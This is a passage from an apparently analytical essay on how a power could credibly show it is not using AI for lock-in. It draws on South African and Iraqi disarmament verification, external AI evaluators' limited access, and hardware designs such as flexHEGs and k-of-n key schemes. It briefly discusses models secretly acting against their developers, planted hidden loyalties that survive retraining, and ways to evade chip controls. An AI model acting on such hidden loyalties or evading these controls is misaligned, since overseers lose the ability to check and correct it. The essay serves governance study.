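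The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing. In the later review, METR's evaluators saw much more, and Anthropic gave up the veto but redacted much more. Coe and Vaynman's argument would predict this pattern, although the two reviews covered different subjects, so greater access may not fully explain the difference.

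OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and none of them provides what Altman had promised:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
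| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. thezvi calls the agreements worthwhile but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. A company that was only pretending to be open would want the same short stays, fixed subject and list of approved interviewees.

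Money can weaken an evaluator's independence too. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A rival government would pay its own inspectors, who could not hope for a later contract with the host.

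The embedded evaluators ask whether a model might act against its developer. Inspectors worried about lock-in would instead have to ask whether it serves its developer, or that developer's government, too faithfully. A model could pass the first test perfectly and still fail the second. Evaluators are not yet good even at the first, narrower job. AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that current methods are far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

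Although Anthropic chose METR and encouraged its own staff to talk to the evaluators, it withheld its model architecture from them, partly because they might also work for other companies. An American or Chinese government would have much stronger reasons to withhold such information from inspectors who report to its main competitor. It would probably start by offering them less than Anthropic did, perhaps the chip counts and power meters at a few civilian sites, and expand their access only after its rival had done the same.

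## Two states that tried to show they had no hidden weapons

South Africa and Iraq both destroyed secret weapons in the early 1990s and then had to persuade outsiders that none were left. Both had already misled inspectors. The IAEA found South Africa's account consistent with the evidence within six months of the country's public admission. The United States and Britain still disbelieved Iraq in 2003, when they invaded and found no stocks of banned weapons.

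### What South Africa opened

By November 1989 South Africa had six finished nuclear devices and the uranium core of a seventh. That month F. W. de Klerk's government stopped production, and in February 1990 he ordered officials to dismantle them all. Armscor, the state arms company, returned the last of the melted-down uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September 1991, ten days before the country's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect.

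South Africa's government then declared the uranium but not the bombs. The stockpile contained hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade material, and Kelley, an American nuclear weapons engineer, treats it as the first official sign of a weapons programme (Kelley, 2020). The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which South Africa had joined in July 1991, did not require it to disclose past weapons. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those then under way in Iraq.

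Inspectors therefore worked for more than a year from an incomplete account. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes a visit to Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where the hosts said the air force used a large metal building for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. No test had taken place, but the site had two shafts dug for nuclear tests in the 1970s. The inspectors also found no evidence that the official list of facilities was incomplete, although it left out the plant where Armscor had built five of the bombs. Armscor had emptied and decontaminated that plant before the agreement took effect, so the list may have complied with the rules.

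De Klerk disclosed the weapons programme to parliament on 24 March 1993, and two inspectors who were already in the country visited the main weapons plants the next day. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the government let the agency's team into every facility the team asked to see, including some the government had not listed. The team saw assembly halls, storage vaults and a disused coal mine that had once held the first device. It interviewed the programme's principal staff and compared serial numbers on surviving parts with the log books. Inspectors watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete. South Africa also gave the agency a standing invitation to return to any site connected with the programme.

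### How the inspectors reconciled the uranium

The most important question was whether South Africa had kept back enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant separates it into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one, but cannot create or destroy any. Over the plant's lifetime, therefore,

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted waste + losses.

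The waste is hard to account for because there is so much of it. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 711 kilograms of uranium-235. Its books put 312 kilograms in the enriched product and 399 kilograms in the waste, at a concentration of 0.40%. If inspectors measure the waste and find 0.38%, about 20 kilograms appear to be missing, which is close to the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. A small error in the old measurements could produce the same gap even if no uranium was taken.

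South Africa's pilot plant, which made the uranium for its weapons, had this weakness. Its managers had accounted carefully for the enriched product, but had no formal quality-control programme for measurements of the depleted uranium, because it was worth little. In 1992 the inspectors' calculations showed an "apparent discrepancy".

The inspectors rechecked the records of particular runs and shutdowns, and new explanations from the plant's staff removed much of the gap. They also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, using many thousands of operating records and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its process. In the earlier inspection they had compared the declared output with electricity records going back to 1980. To make a hidden bomb's worth of uranium, the plant would have had to run harder or longer than those records indicated. By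 September 1993 the IAEA thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount matched what the plant could have made. A separate audit found that all the weapons uranium the Atomic Energy Corporation had sent to Armscor had been returned.

Some gaps remained. The uranium-235 balance at a second, larger plant still showed a discrepancy, though that plant was designed to make only low enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, or how workers took apart the first device. Most awkwardly, de Klerk had ordered the destruction of the programme's documents on 17 March 1993, and officials finished the day before his speech. There was a good reason to destroy bomb designs, and the inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining drawings, but a government with something to hide would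 also have wanted the documents destroyed.

The IAEA never claimed to have proof. In the *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister*, its head explained that the agency had worded its findings carefully because of the "difficulty, indeed impossibility, of giving categorical statements" in such work. He said the invitation to verify and the offer of full access were vital to the outcome. Heinonen's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) notes that the IAEA did not reach the broader conclusion that *all* nuclear material in South Africa remained in peaceful use until its statement for 2010. Part of that delay was procedural, because the conclusion requires a further inspection agreement that South Africa adopted in 2002.

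Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* reported in 1993 that the African National Congress (ANC), then negotiating an end to white rule, wanted the government to publish its report on the dismantling. It cited an estimate by Gary Milhollin, an American expert, that six bombs would have needed 150 kilograms of enriched uranium, which left another 250 kilograms unexplained. He allowed only 25 kilograms for each bomb, but South Africa's simple gun-type design needs a good deal more, so his assumption may account for much of the gap. According to South African History Online, some researchers still doubt that the government fully disclosed its production or any foreign help. The ANC later provided some reassurance. After winning the April 1994 election, it took over the archives and the staff and had good reason to expose a secret kept by its old enemies, but it announced no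 hidden bombs.

### Iraq destroys its weapons and the evidence

The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms after the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme under international supervision. The IAEA supervised the nuclear part and a new body, UNSCOM, the rest. Iraq could resume oil exports once it had disarmed. It declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons but hid its nuclear and biological programmes.

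The inspectors were more thorough than Saddam Hussein had expected, and in July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq kept no proper record of what it had destroyed. Duelfer's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of the final report of the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, concludes that destroying the weapons this way greatly complicated the inspectors' work and prolonged the sanctions. One of Saddam's advisers thought the decision had harmed Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait.

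The search team, the Iraq Survey Group, could go anywhere in the occupied country, as the Acronym Institute notes, and could question captured officials. It found no evidence that Saddam had possessed stocks of banned weapons in 2003. Even so, its head, Charles Duelfer, acknowledged "the possibility (though small) of remaining WMD" (weapons of mass destruction), as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry. If an occupying power with free access to the archives could not rule out remaining hidden weapons, Saddam's government could not have proved that there were none.

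### Why disclosure looked dangerous to Baghdad

Iraq could still have told the inspectors everything it knew. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why it hesitated. Further revelations made the Security Council unlikely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Suppose sanctions relief was worth 30 to Iraq and admitting its old lies would harm it by 9. Confession would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of relief by more than 30 percentage points, and Iraq had reason to think it would raise that chance much less.

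*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter on Iraq in a 2025 book about coercion, argues that the main obstacle to full openness was convincing Baghdad that the sanctions could ever end. The United States could not commit to stop punishing Iraq, whatever Iraq did. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-1* notes that from 1998 US law called for a different government in Iraq. Saddam therefore had little reason to expect the United States to reward him for honesty.

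Saddam was also worried about Iran. He believed that chemical weapons and missiles had saved Iraq in the war of 1980–88, and he feared that inspections would reveal how weak Iraq had become. Duelfer concludes that Saddam felt obliged to bluff about weapons he no longer had. The evidence that he bluffed deliberately is weaker than the fame of the claim suggests. It comes largely from prisoners who feared prosecution, and they agreed that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. The dilemma Braut-Hegghammer describes would have existed without the threat from Iran.

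Iraq had legitimate secrets too. The Intercept (2015) argues that during the 1990s the United States routinely collected military information through the inspections and used it for targeting. Saddam was convinced that inspectors could reveal his whereabouts to American bombers, and in 1998 he kept them out of a party headquarters for that reason, according to one former official. Managed access might have helped with such sites, but only if each side had trusted the other to follow the rules.

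Finally, Saddam could not be sure that his subordinates were telling him the truth or carrying out his orders. Braut-Hegghammer calls these principal-agent problems, meaning the difficulty of controlling subordinates who know more than their leader and have their own interests. In 1991 Hussein Kamel said he would have scientists hide evidence of the biological programme in their homes. By 1997 the government was making staff certify, on pain of death, that they had no such papers. Saddam's boasts had also led many generals to believe in a hidden arsenal, and they were shocked when he told them in December 2002 that it did not exist. One minister wondered whether the Americans knew of something that he did not.

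### Why partial cooperation looked like guilt

Iraq seldom admitted anything that inspectors had not found or were not about to find. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) quotes Gudrun Harrer's account of the inspections, in which she blames this piecemeal approach for Iraq's loss of credibility. She gives the example of a filament-winding machine, which can make parts for uranium centrifuges. If Iraq had declared it after inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it, they would only have asked what else was missing.

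Their suspicion was reasonable, because a state will admit to a factory that inspectors have already found whether it has nothing else to hide or is hiding ten more. The admission therefore does not help inspectors tell which is true, while the earlier denial shows that the state is willing to lie.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan, and the Iraqi government feared what he would reveal. It withdrew its declaration on biological weapons and admitted to a larger programme. Security officers burned about a quarter of a collection of weapons documents and trucked the rest to Kamel's chicken farm, where the government led inspectors to the boxes as though he alone had hidden them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the lids, as if someone had just thrown dirt over them. Iraq regarded the handover as a gesture of goodwill, but UNSCOM concluded that the country's top leaders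 had organised the deception, and began to search those leaders' offices for documents. The government came to expect more scrutiny when it cooperated, and worked to weaken the sanctions instead. It stopped cooperating in 1998, and American and British air strikes followed that December.

Iraq cooperated much more in its last attempt. As American forces gathered, Saddam told his commanders to open their units to inspectors day or night. Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, a new UN inspection body, UNMOVIC, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Iraq relaxed its opposition to private interviews with scientists and began to destroy missiles that inspectors judged illegal. But with an invasion force on its border, a government that still had banned weapons might also have moved them elsewhere and then let inspectors in. Iraq's cooperation was therefore weaker evidence than the same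 conduct would have been in 1991.

### What made the difference

Differences in the inspectors' skill do not explain why the two attempts ended so differently. Dillon, who described the South African verification with von Baeckmann and Perricos in the IAEA's bulletin in 1995, was by then already deputy head of the agency's team for Iraq. He was also one of the officials who visited the chicken farm.

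A change in the regime's aims is a more plausible explanation. De Klerk was negotiating the end of the system that the bombs existed to protect, whereas Saddam, according to several of his closest officials, meant to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions were lifted. The governments that distrusted Iraq were wrong about its stocks but may well have been right about its intentions, which inspecting empty warehouses could not have changed. This explanation is incomplete, though, because South Africa's new aims did not count as evidence until it disclosed the weapons programme. De Klerk's aims had changed by early 1990, but his government kept the programme secret for another three years, and inspectors who knew nothing of the change remained suspicious.

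South Africa also kept better records. Its agreement required only five years of them, but many of the plant records went back to the mid-1970s. The agency believed South Africa even though it had burned its weapons documents, while Iraq handed over a large collection of papers stored on a farm and lost credibility. The outcome depended on whether inspectors could test the records against something their owner did not control. They could compare South Africa's records with the physics of enrichment and with the uranium in the store. They cannot make a similar comparison for anthrax that has been poured away.

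The reward a state expects for honesty can explain why it discloses, but not why others believe it. Expected rewards explain a good deal about Iraq's conduct in the 1990s. South Africa, however, was not candid at once, even though it was on its way back into the world economy. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on South Africa on 10 July 1991, the day the country joined the treaty, though it did so because of political reform. By December 2002 Saddam's survival depended on being believed, and his greater openness still failed to convince Washington.

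Saddam had a reason to look stronger than he was, because Iran was watching too. Fear of Iran cannot fully explain his behaviour, though, since he opened his sites in 2002 while Iran was still next door. South Africa faced no comparable threat from a neighbour by 1993, because Cuban troops had left Angola and Namibia was independent. But political strife at home made an admission difficult and probably contributed to the delay. An AI power with several rivals could find it even harder to reassure them, because evidence that reassures one may reveal the power's weaknesses to another.

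Prior belief may have mattered most by the end. If a state passes the imperfect check from the earlier example, a receiver who started out 90% confident of its honesty becomes about 96% confident, but one who started at 10% reaches only about 21%. Iraq had used chemical weapons, invaded Kuwait and lied for years, so confidence in its honesty started low. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States also became less willing to live with doubt. According to Duelfer, Baghdad failed to appreciate this change.

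South Africa had a poor reputation too, and had misled inspectors as recently as 1992. But its confession matched what foreign governments already suspected, so it only had to persuade them that the bombs were gone. It also disclosed the whole programme at once, before the inspectors had proved anything, although their suspicions were growing. The most useful lesson for a power with an embarrassing past is probably that one full admission made early can be more convincing than a series of small ones, each made after a new discovery.

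### Where the comparison breaks down

The South African method depended on uranium-235, which inspectors can weigh and no government can copy. Lock-in involves no comparable material. If a state surrenders a disloyal model but keeps a copy, comparing inputs with outputs will not reveal it, and even careful accounts of chip-hours would probably miss a planted loyalty. A hidden copy of a model could also be running within hours, while a country that has dismantled its enrichment plant needs years to build another.

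The politics also differed from those between two leading AI powers. South Africa and Iraq were weaker states under pressure from stronger ones, and Iraq accepted inspectors only because it had lost a war. Neither could demand the same access in return. It is also uncertain whether the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 because it did not believe Iraq had disarmed. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians into a security school, which thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, perfect disclosure might not have prevented the invasion.

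Two cases cannot establish a rule. South Africa's aims had changed, and it had better records, better prospects, quieter borders and a more receptive audience than Iraq, so nobody can tell from these cases alone how much each factor contributed. To separate these factors, one would need a government like Saddam's with records like South Africa's. The historical record is also biased, because a state that successfully hid a few bombs would appear in it as another South Africa.

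## Sharing control of the training infrastructure

When South Africa filled its test shafts with sand and concrete, it revealed their location and gave up their use. A power suspected of lock-in could similarly give up sole control of the machines that train and run its AI models. Under distributed control, no single state can run or redirect these machines without others. Disclosure and inspection work mainly by exposing a faker, whereas distributed control limits what even an undetected faker can do.

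To keep its values locked in, a regime needs computing power to run its loyal models, train their successors and correct any drift. If other states can stop the machines that do this, or restore an earlier version of a model, the regime's hold on power is less secure and so worth less to it. This loss is D in the deterrence condition, and in the earlier worked example D had to be at least 10. If the lock-in is worth 20 to the faker, shared control has to destroy at least half of that value.

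An honest power also loses something by sharing control, because other states can then interrupt computing that its hospitals and ministries rely on, and may do so for reasons unrelated to lock-in. Four designs handle this tradeoff differently.

### Chips hosted in another country

Patell and Guest suggest that a state could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. The state would still own the chips and use them remotely, sending code and data for training runs over the network without interference from the host. But the host would control the building and the power supply, and could seize or destroy the chips if the owner broke its commitment to restraint. Harack and colleagues discuss a similar idea for verifying agreements.

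This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds an asset as security for a promise, so it is a reducible cost. Money in escrow has to go back to its owner eventually, and an aggressive state could wait until then to attack. Chips avoid this problem because the owner can use them while the host holds them, so the deposit can last indefinitely.

The deposit has to be large. Suppose domination is worth 20 to an aggressive state and all its AI chips together are worth 50. It would have to keep at least 40% of them abroad for their loss to deter it. If it thought it had a one-in-four chance of getting them back intact by force, the share would rise to about 53%. As a partial remedy, Patell and Guest propose that the host destroy the chips as soon as it notices an attack on the rival. The aggressor would then have to strike both countries at the same time. But an aggressor with a large lead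 in AI might be able to do that, and its remote access to the site already gives it a possible way in.

The host needs to be monitored too. If it could keep the chips it seized, it would have a reason to invent a breach, so the owner is safer under an agreement that only allows the host to destroy them. The host must also be able to resist pressure from both rivals, and few countries are strong enough to do that.

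A host gains leverage over the owner of the hardware but little say over what the owner trains. It can cut off the electricity, but it does not know whether the model on the machines is loyal to a party, and the owner can copy the finished weights home at any time.

### Chips that need fresh permission to run

A state could instead keep its chips at home and share control over what they are allowed to do. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that reads everything going in and out of the chip. They call this device a flexHEG. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

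The owner keeps the chips, and a group of states holds the digital keys that approve the rules the chips enforce. Each set of rules expires, perhaps after three months, and the chips stop working unless the group approves a new set. Expiry is more reliable than a remote off-switch because an owner could block a signal to stop but cannot forge a renewal that the other states have withheld.

A rule might limit every training run to 10²⁶ calculations unless the group approves a larger one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how thousands of chips could keep count of a run's calculations. Each device attaches a log to the data it sends, listing each chip's contribution separately because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 calculations and passes the result to a second chip, which does 1,000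 more and sends it back. If the first chip added the returned total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

An owner might also try to split a forbidden run into several permitted ones by disguising a half-trained model as data for a new run. To prevent this, the devices could reject outside data unless an auditor had inspected it or had seen it at least three months earlier. Chaining ten runs of the maximum size would then take more than two years.

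In a dispute, the other states stop approving new rules, and the chips stop when the current rules expire. A state that had just installed a three-month set of rules could ignore its partners for that long. Shorter periods reduce this risk but require every data centre operator to renew more often.

Rivals also have to trust the device itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each of two hostile blocs could make its own version of the second processor. Every device would contain both versions and lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors could also thoroughly test one in every thousand finished devices, which would give them about a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

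Such a device can enforce a limit on the size of a training run, but it can't determine a computation's political purpose. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could easily detect whether it was flying a drone, much less whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. People still have to decide whether a run that needs approval would help to entrench a regime.

### How many keys a decision should need

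The group could require signatures from all members or only some. Under a k-of-n rule, n states hold keys and any k of them can approve a change. The device checks each signature against a list of authorised holders, ignores duplicates and accepts the change once it has k valid signatures. States could use the same method to approve individual training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

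Suppose five states hold keys and any three can approve. A state that wants to start a large training run signs the request itself and needs two more signatures. If three states refuse, the run cannot start, however harmless it is. In general, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals. (Aarne and Petrie put it at n − k, but two refusals out of five still leave three states that can sign.)

Three states acting together can also capture the system. They could approve their own runs and reject everyone else's, or write a rule that slows down the kind of chip the other two use. The capture could be permanent, because the three could use an update to remove the other two from the list of states that approve later updates.

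Raising k makes capture harder and blocking easier. Suppose each state independently has a 10% chance of joining a plot to capture the system and a 10% chance of refusing a reasonable request.

| Signatures required | States needed for capture | Chance of capture | States needed to block | Chance of unreasonable blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
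| 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

The 3-of-5 rule looks attractive here only because the states act independently. If three of them are close allies that always vote together, the chance of capture rises from 0.9% to at least 10%. A power whose rival had two allies in the group would never accept this rule. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, which would mean a small group whose members must all agree, perhaps with the smaller countries sharing one key.

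If chips stop working when their rules expire, any state with a veto could shut down everyone's computing by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules without changing them. But a few states might then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of their own data centres. The devices that hold the signing keys could number every approval to prevent any state from signing two that conflict, but nobody has worked out the details.

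A rival worried about lock-in will want to be able to stop a large training run unilaterally. The owner will worry most about losing models that its hospitals already use. The group could satisfy both by requiring unanimity for large new runs while guaranteeing that some everyday uses can always continue. Aarne and Petrie compare such a guarantee to a bill of rights. The guarantee might include permanent permission to run particular models that the group has judged safe. That would help a faker if one of those models had a hidden loyalty, because the group could never withdraw its permission.

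### A facility with several owners

Rivals could also train their most capable models together at one site. Aarne and Petrie briefly mention this option, in the form of a shared international project that would do all frontier AI development. The partners would own the chips jointly and staff the site with mixed teams. Before a training run, each partner could examine the code and training data. During the run, each could stop the machines. If each kept copies of the checkpoints, any partner could show the others where a suspicious change had begun and propose restarting from an earlier checkpoint.

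This design gives the partners much more insight into a model than a sealed chip would. The leading power also gives up the most under it, because its partners learn how it builds its models. Aarne and Petrie call it a significant political demand but think it could grow out of milder forms of sharing.

A less ambitious version would include only allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an American-led partnership could be a main site for inspections that reassure other states. A rival outside the partnership could learn from inspections what happened there, but it would not share control and so could not stop anything.

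The partner that hosts the site has a large advantage in a dispute. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France. After the 1979 revolution the two countries fell out, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Choosing a neutral location would reduce this advantage. The partners could also encrypt the weights so that no one could use them without a key from each partner, although a host that seized the site would still have the chips.

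### Whether an agreement would survive a sudden defection

Aarne and Petrie examine whether an agreement based on flexHEGs would last if one side could suddenly leave it. They imagine two blocs that each value keeping the agreement at 1. If one bloc breaks it, a race follows. Winning the race is worth U. Losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI. Let x be the chance of catastrophe, and let w be the defector's chance of winning if there is none. Neither bloc gains by defecting as long as

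U(1 − x)w < 1.

For their main example, Aarne and Petrie assume that U is at most 1.5 and x is at least 10%. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. With these values, a bloc should defect only if it is more than about 74% confident of winning. Aarne and Petrie think flexHEGs could reveal a breach quickly enough to make such confidence very unlikely.

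The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If U is 2, a 56% chance of winning is enough to justify defecting, unless the chance of catastrophe is also higher. At a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, the threshold returns to 75%. If x is greater than 1 − 1/U, defecting does not pay even for a bloc that is sure to win. (The paper gives this limit as 1/U, which does not follow from its own condition.)

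Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes racing more attractive than the model implies. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example falls from 74% to about 68%.

The argument is much weaker for a faker. If a faker values permanent rule at 5, it should defect even with a 23% chance of winning. A rival that responded immediately might limit that chance to 50%, but the faker would still defect unless it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 60%. Fast detection may keep an honest power from giving in to temptation, but only a large penalty or serious damage to the lock-in is likely to restrain a faker that wants permanent rule that badly.

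Aarne and Petrie also reach a conclusion that counts against strict joint control. They think agreements would probably be more stable if they relied on devices that only report what chips are doing, rather than devices that enforce rules. If the devices only report, a bloc that detects a breach can start racing at once, so the defector gets little head start. If they enforce rules and one bloc secretly finds a way round them, the other bloc's chips stay restricted until it can remove the devices' limits. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a world in which a few hours of unrestricted computing could give one side a decisive advantage, which they do not find very plausible at present.

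But a device that only reports gives nobody a way to stop or reverse a lock-in. Two powers that mainly fear being overtaken may do better with reporting, but if they fear lock-in, they have a stronger reason to accept the risks of enforcement.

### How the designs fare against each way of faking

An undisclosed system runs on chips outside shared control, so all four designs fail against it unless inspectors can account for nearly every chip. Even then, the faker may have copied a loyal model to an unlisted site before the agreement began. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

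Better training methods will make hidden work easier. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 310 in five years. Hidden chips may not have to be in one place. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, although the most capable models are much larger.

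A stolen or hidden model still needs chips to run on. One copy can give advice, but a regime that wants AI to staff its ministries and police needs many copies running at once. If other states can shut down most of the country's chips, they can limit what the hidden model can do without finding it. This ability matters more as the regime runs more of its weapons and factories on those chips.

Shared control could disrupt a hidden objective more. Partners in a joint facility could insist on retraining every model on jointly chosen data. FlexHEGs could then encrypt the finished weights so that only approved devices could run them, which would make it hard for a ministry to substitute its own version. But partners that did not know what triggered the hidden objective might retrain the model without removing it.

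These designs give outsiders crude leverage against institutional entrenchment. In the earlier example of the self-appointing council, other states could let the permissions for the army's AI systems expire. That would weaken the council, but it would also leave the country less able to defend itself, so even an honest power would probably exempt its armed forces. Petrie and colleagues also say it would be very difficult to prevent an army from swapping out the flexHEGs in its weapons once a conflict began.

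The designs work best against later entrenchment. A government that decides in year six to lock in its values would have to defeat the devices that enforce the rules on its chips or gradually replace the chips with unrestricted ones. Either would take time and might alert its rivals. Petrie and colleagues also suggest binding commitments, in which an owner sets rules on its own devices that it cannot cancel for a fixed period. If each side promises to renew well before that period ends, a missed renewal gives the other side early warning.

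### Whether shared control is itself a lock-in

Many governments would say that this arrangement resembles the lock-in it is meant to prevent. Under a flexHEG agreement, a few states would hold keys to most of the world's AI computing, and sealed hardware would enforce their decisions even if public opinion changed. If today's leading powers each kept a veto, they could prevent newcomers from ever gaining an equal say. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such a regime would have great potential for abuse. Ansari adds that the power to disable other countries' chips would give its holders political leverage that many states would find unacceptable.

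Expiry dates are one possible reply, but their effect depends on what happens when they pass. If the chips stop working, the states that hold the keys gain power, because everyone else has to keep asking them for permission. If the restrictions end, a faker can wait for the date. It may be better to make the keys themselves expire, say after ten years, so that the states have to renegotiate who holds them. A short extension of the old rules could keep the chips running during the talks.

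Exit rights could also help. A state that makes its own chips can already leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones, but a state that buys its chips cannot. An agreement could allow any member to leave after two years' notice and have the limits on its chips removed. A faker could use this right too, but its rivals would have two years to prepare, far more than a secret breach would give them.

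Another safeguard is to let the rules become looser but never stricter. This would stop a group that had captured the system from using stricter rules to increase its control. It would also stop the members from tightening the rules in response to unforeseen dangers, so the first rules would have to be very strict. Aarne and Petrie describe a system that initially bans all computing above a moderate size and then adds exceptions, an approach they admit may seem extreme.

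These replies only partly solve the problem. An agreement that members can easily leave or change does little to stop a patient faker, and one they cannot change is a lock-in as Finnveden and his co-authors define it. A reasonable compromise would let the key holders stop large new training runs but not decide what anyone's models believe or whom they serve. Even that is a great deal of power if progress in most fields comes to depend on AI.

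### What exists in late 2026

No rival powers are known to share control of the machines that train their most capable models. Hosting chips abroad is the option closest to being practical, since companies already use foreign data centres remotely. But there is no treaty, no host that both sides trust and no reliable way to destroy the chips on short notice.

FlexHEGs are still a proposal, although parts of the technology exist. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 chip already has secret keys built in at the factory and can prove to outsiders which approved low-level software it is running. Its designers meant these features for commercial security, not to resist a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing research and development, and gives joint cryptographic approval of training runs the lowest rating, "speculative", because nobody had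 built a prototype. Open questions include how to choose the signatories and what should happen when one does not answer.

Petrie and Aarne's estimates of how long the work would take depend on how deeply engineers build the device into the chip:

| Approach | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Enclosures that show signs of tampering, added to existing data centres | 1–3 years |
| A working system added to existing chips or through a software update, if integration proves easy | 2–4 years |
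| Devices built into new chips, until those chips replace older ones in frontier development | 3.7–7.9 years |

In the last estimate, changing the leading chip designs takes 1 to 4 years from when a manufacturer begins serious work, and the older chips take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete. If a manufacturer began at the end of 2026, the new chips would take over between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres companies planned to build before 2030. Each data centre that opens without them adds to the stock of unrestricted chips that a later agreement would have to account for.

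## Small steps answered in kind

A government would probably begin with a small concession, watch what its rival did in return, and offer more only if the response was good. This approach is called staged reciprocity. The government is unlikely to limit its chips, or let a rival's inspectors live at its data centres, as a first step. Starting small lets two powers that distrust each other begin without either risking much, but a rival that plans to cheat can match each small concession until it reaches a step where cheating is worthwhile.

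### Osgood's rules for going first

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known version in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side would make a series of concessions without waiting for a treaty, and the other side's answers would decide how far it went. His main rules for the side that goes first were:

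- Keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to resist a conventional attack.
- Take larger risks only as the other side returns the earlier concessions.
- Spread the concessions over different fields and different parts of the world.
- Announce each one in advance, as part of a declared policy of reducing tension.
- Invite the other side to answer in some form.
- Carry out the concession on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything.
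- Continue for a considerable time even if no answer comes.
- Choose concessions that are unambiguous and easy to verify.

A concession made on schedule, before the other side has promised anything, is evidence that the initiator is not hostile, because it accepts a risk without knowing how the other side will respond. The rule that the initiator must keep enough weapons to protect itself limits the value of this evidence, because a hostile state could make the same concession if it would remain almost as safe as before.

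Osgood didn't say how large a concession must be to overcome this difficulty. He reasoned from the psychology of leaders under tension, and Walsh (2007) notes in *Do States Play Signaling Games?* that psychological approaches have struggled to explain consistently what people learn from signals, and when. Game theory gives a more definite answer.

### How large the first step should be

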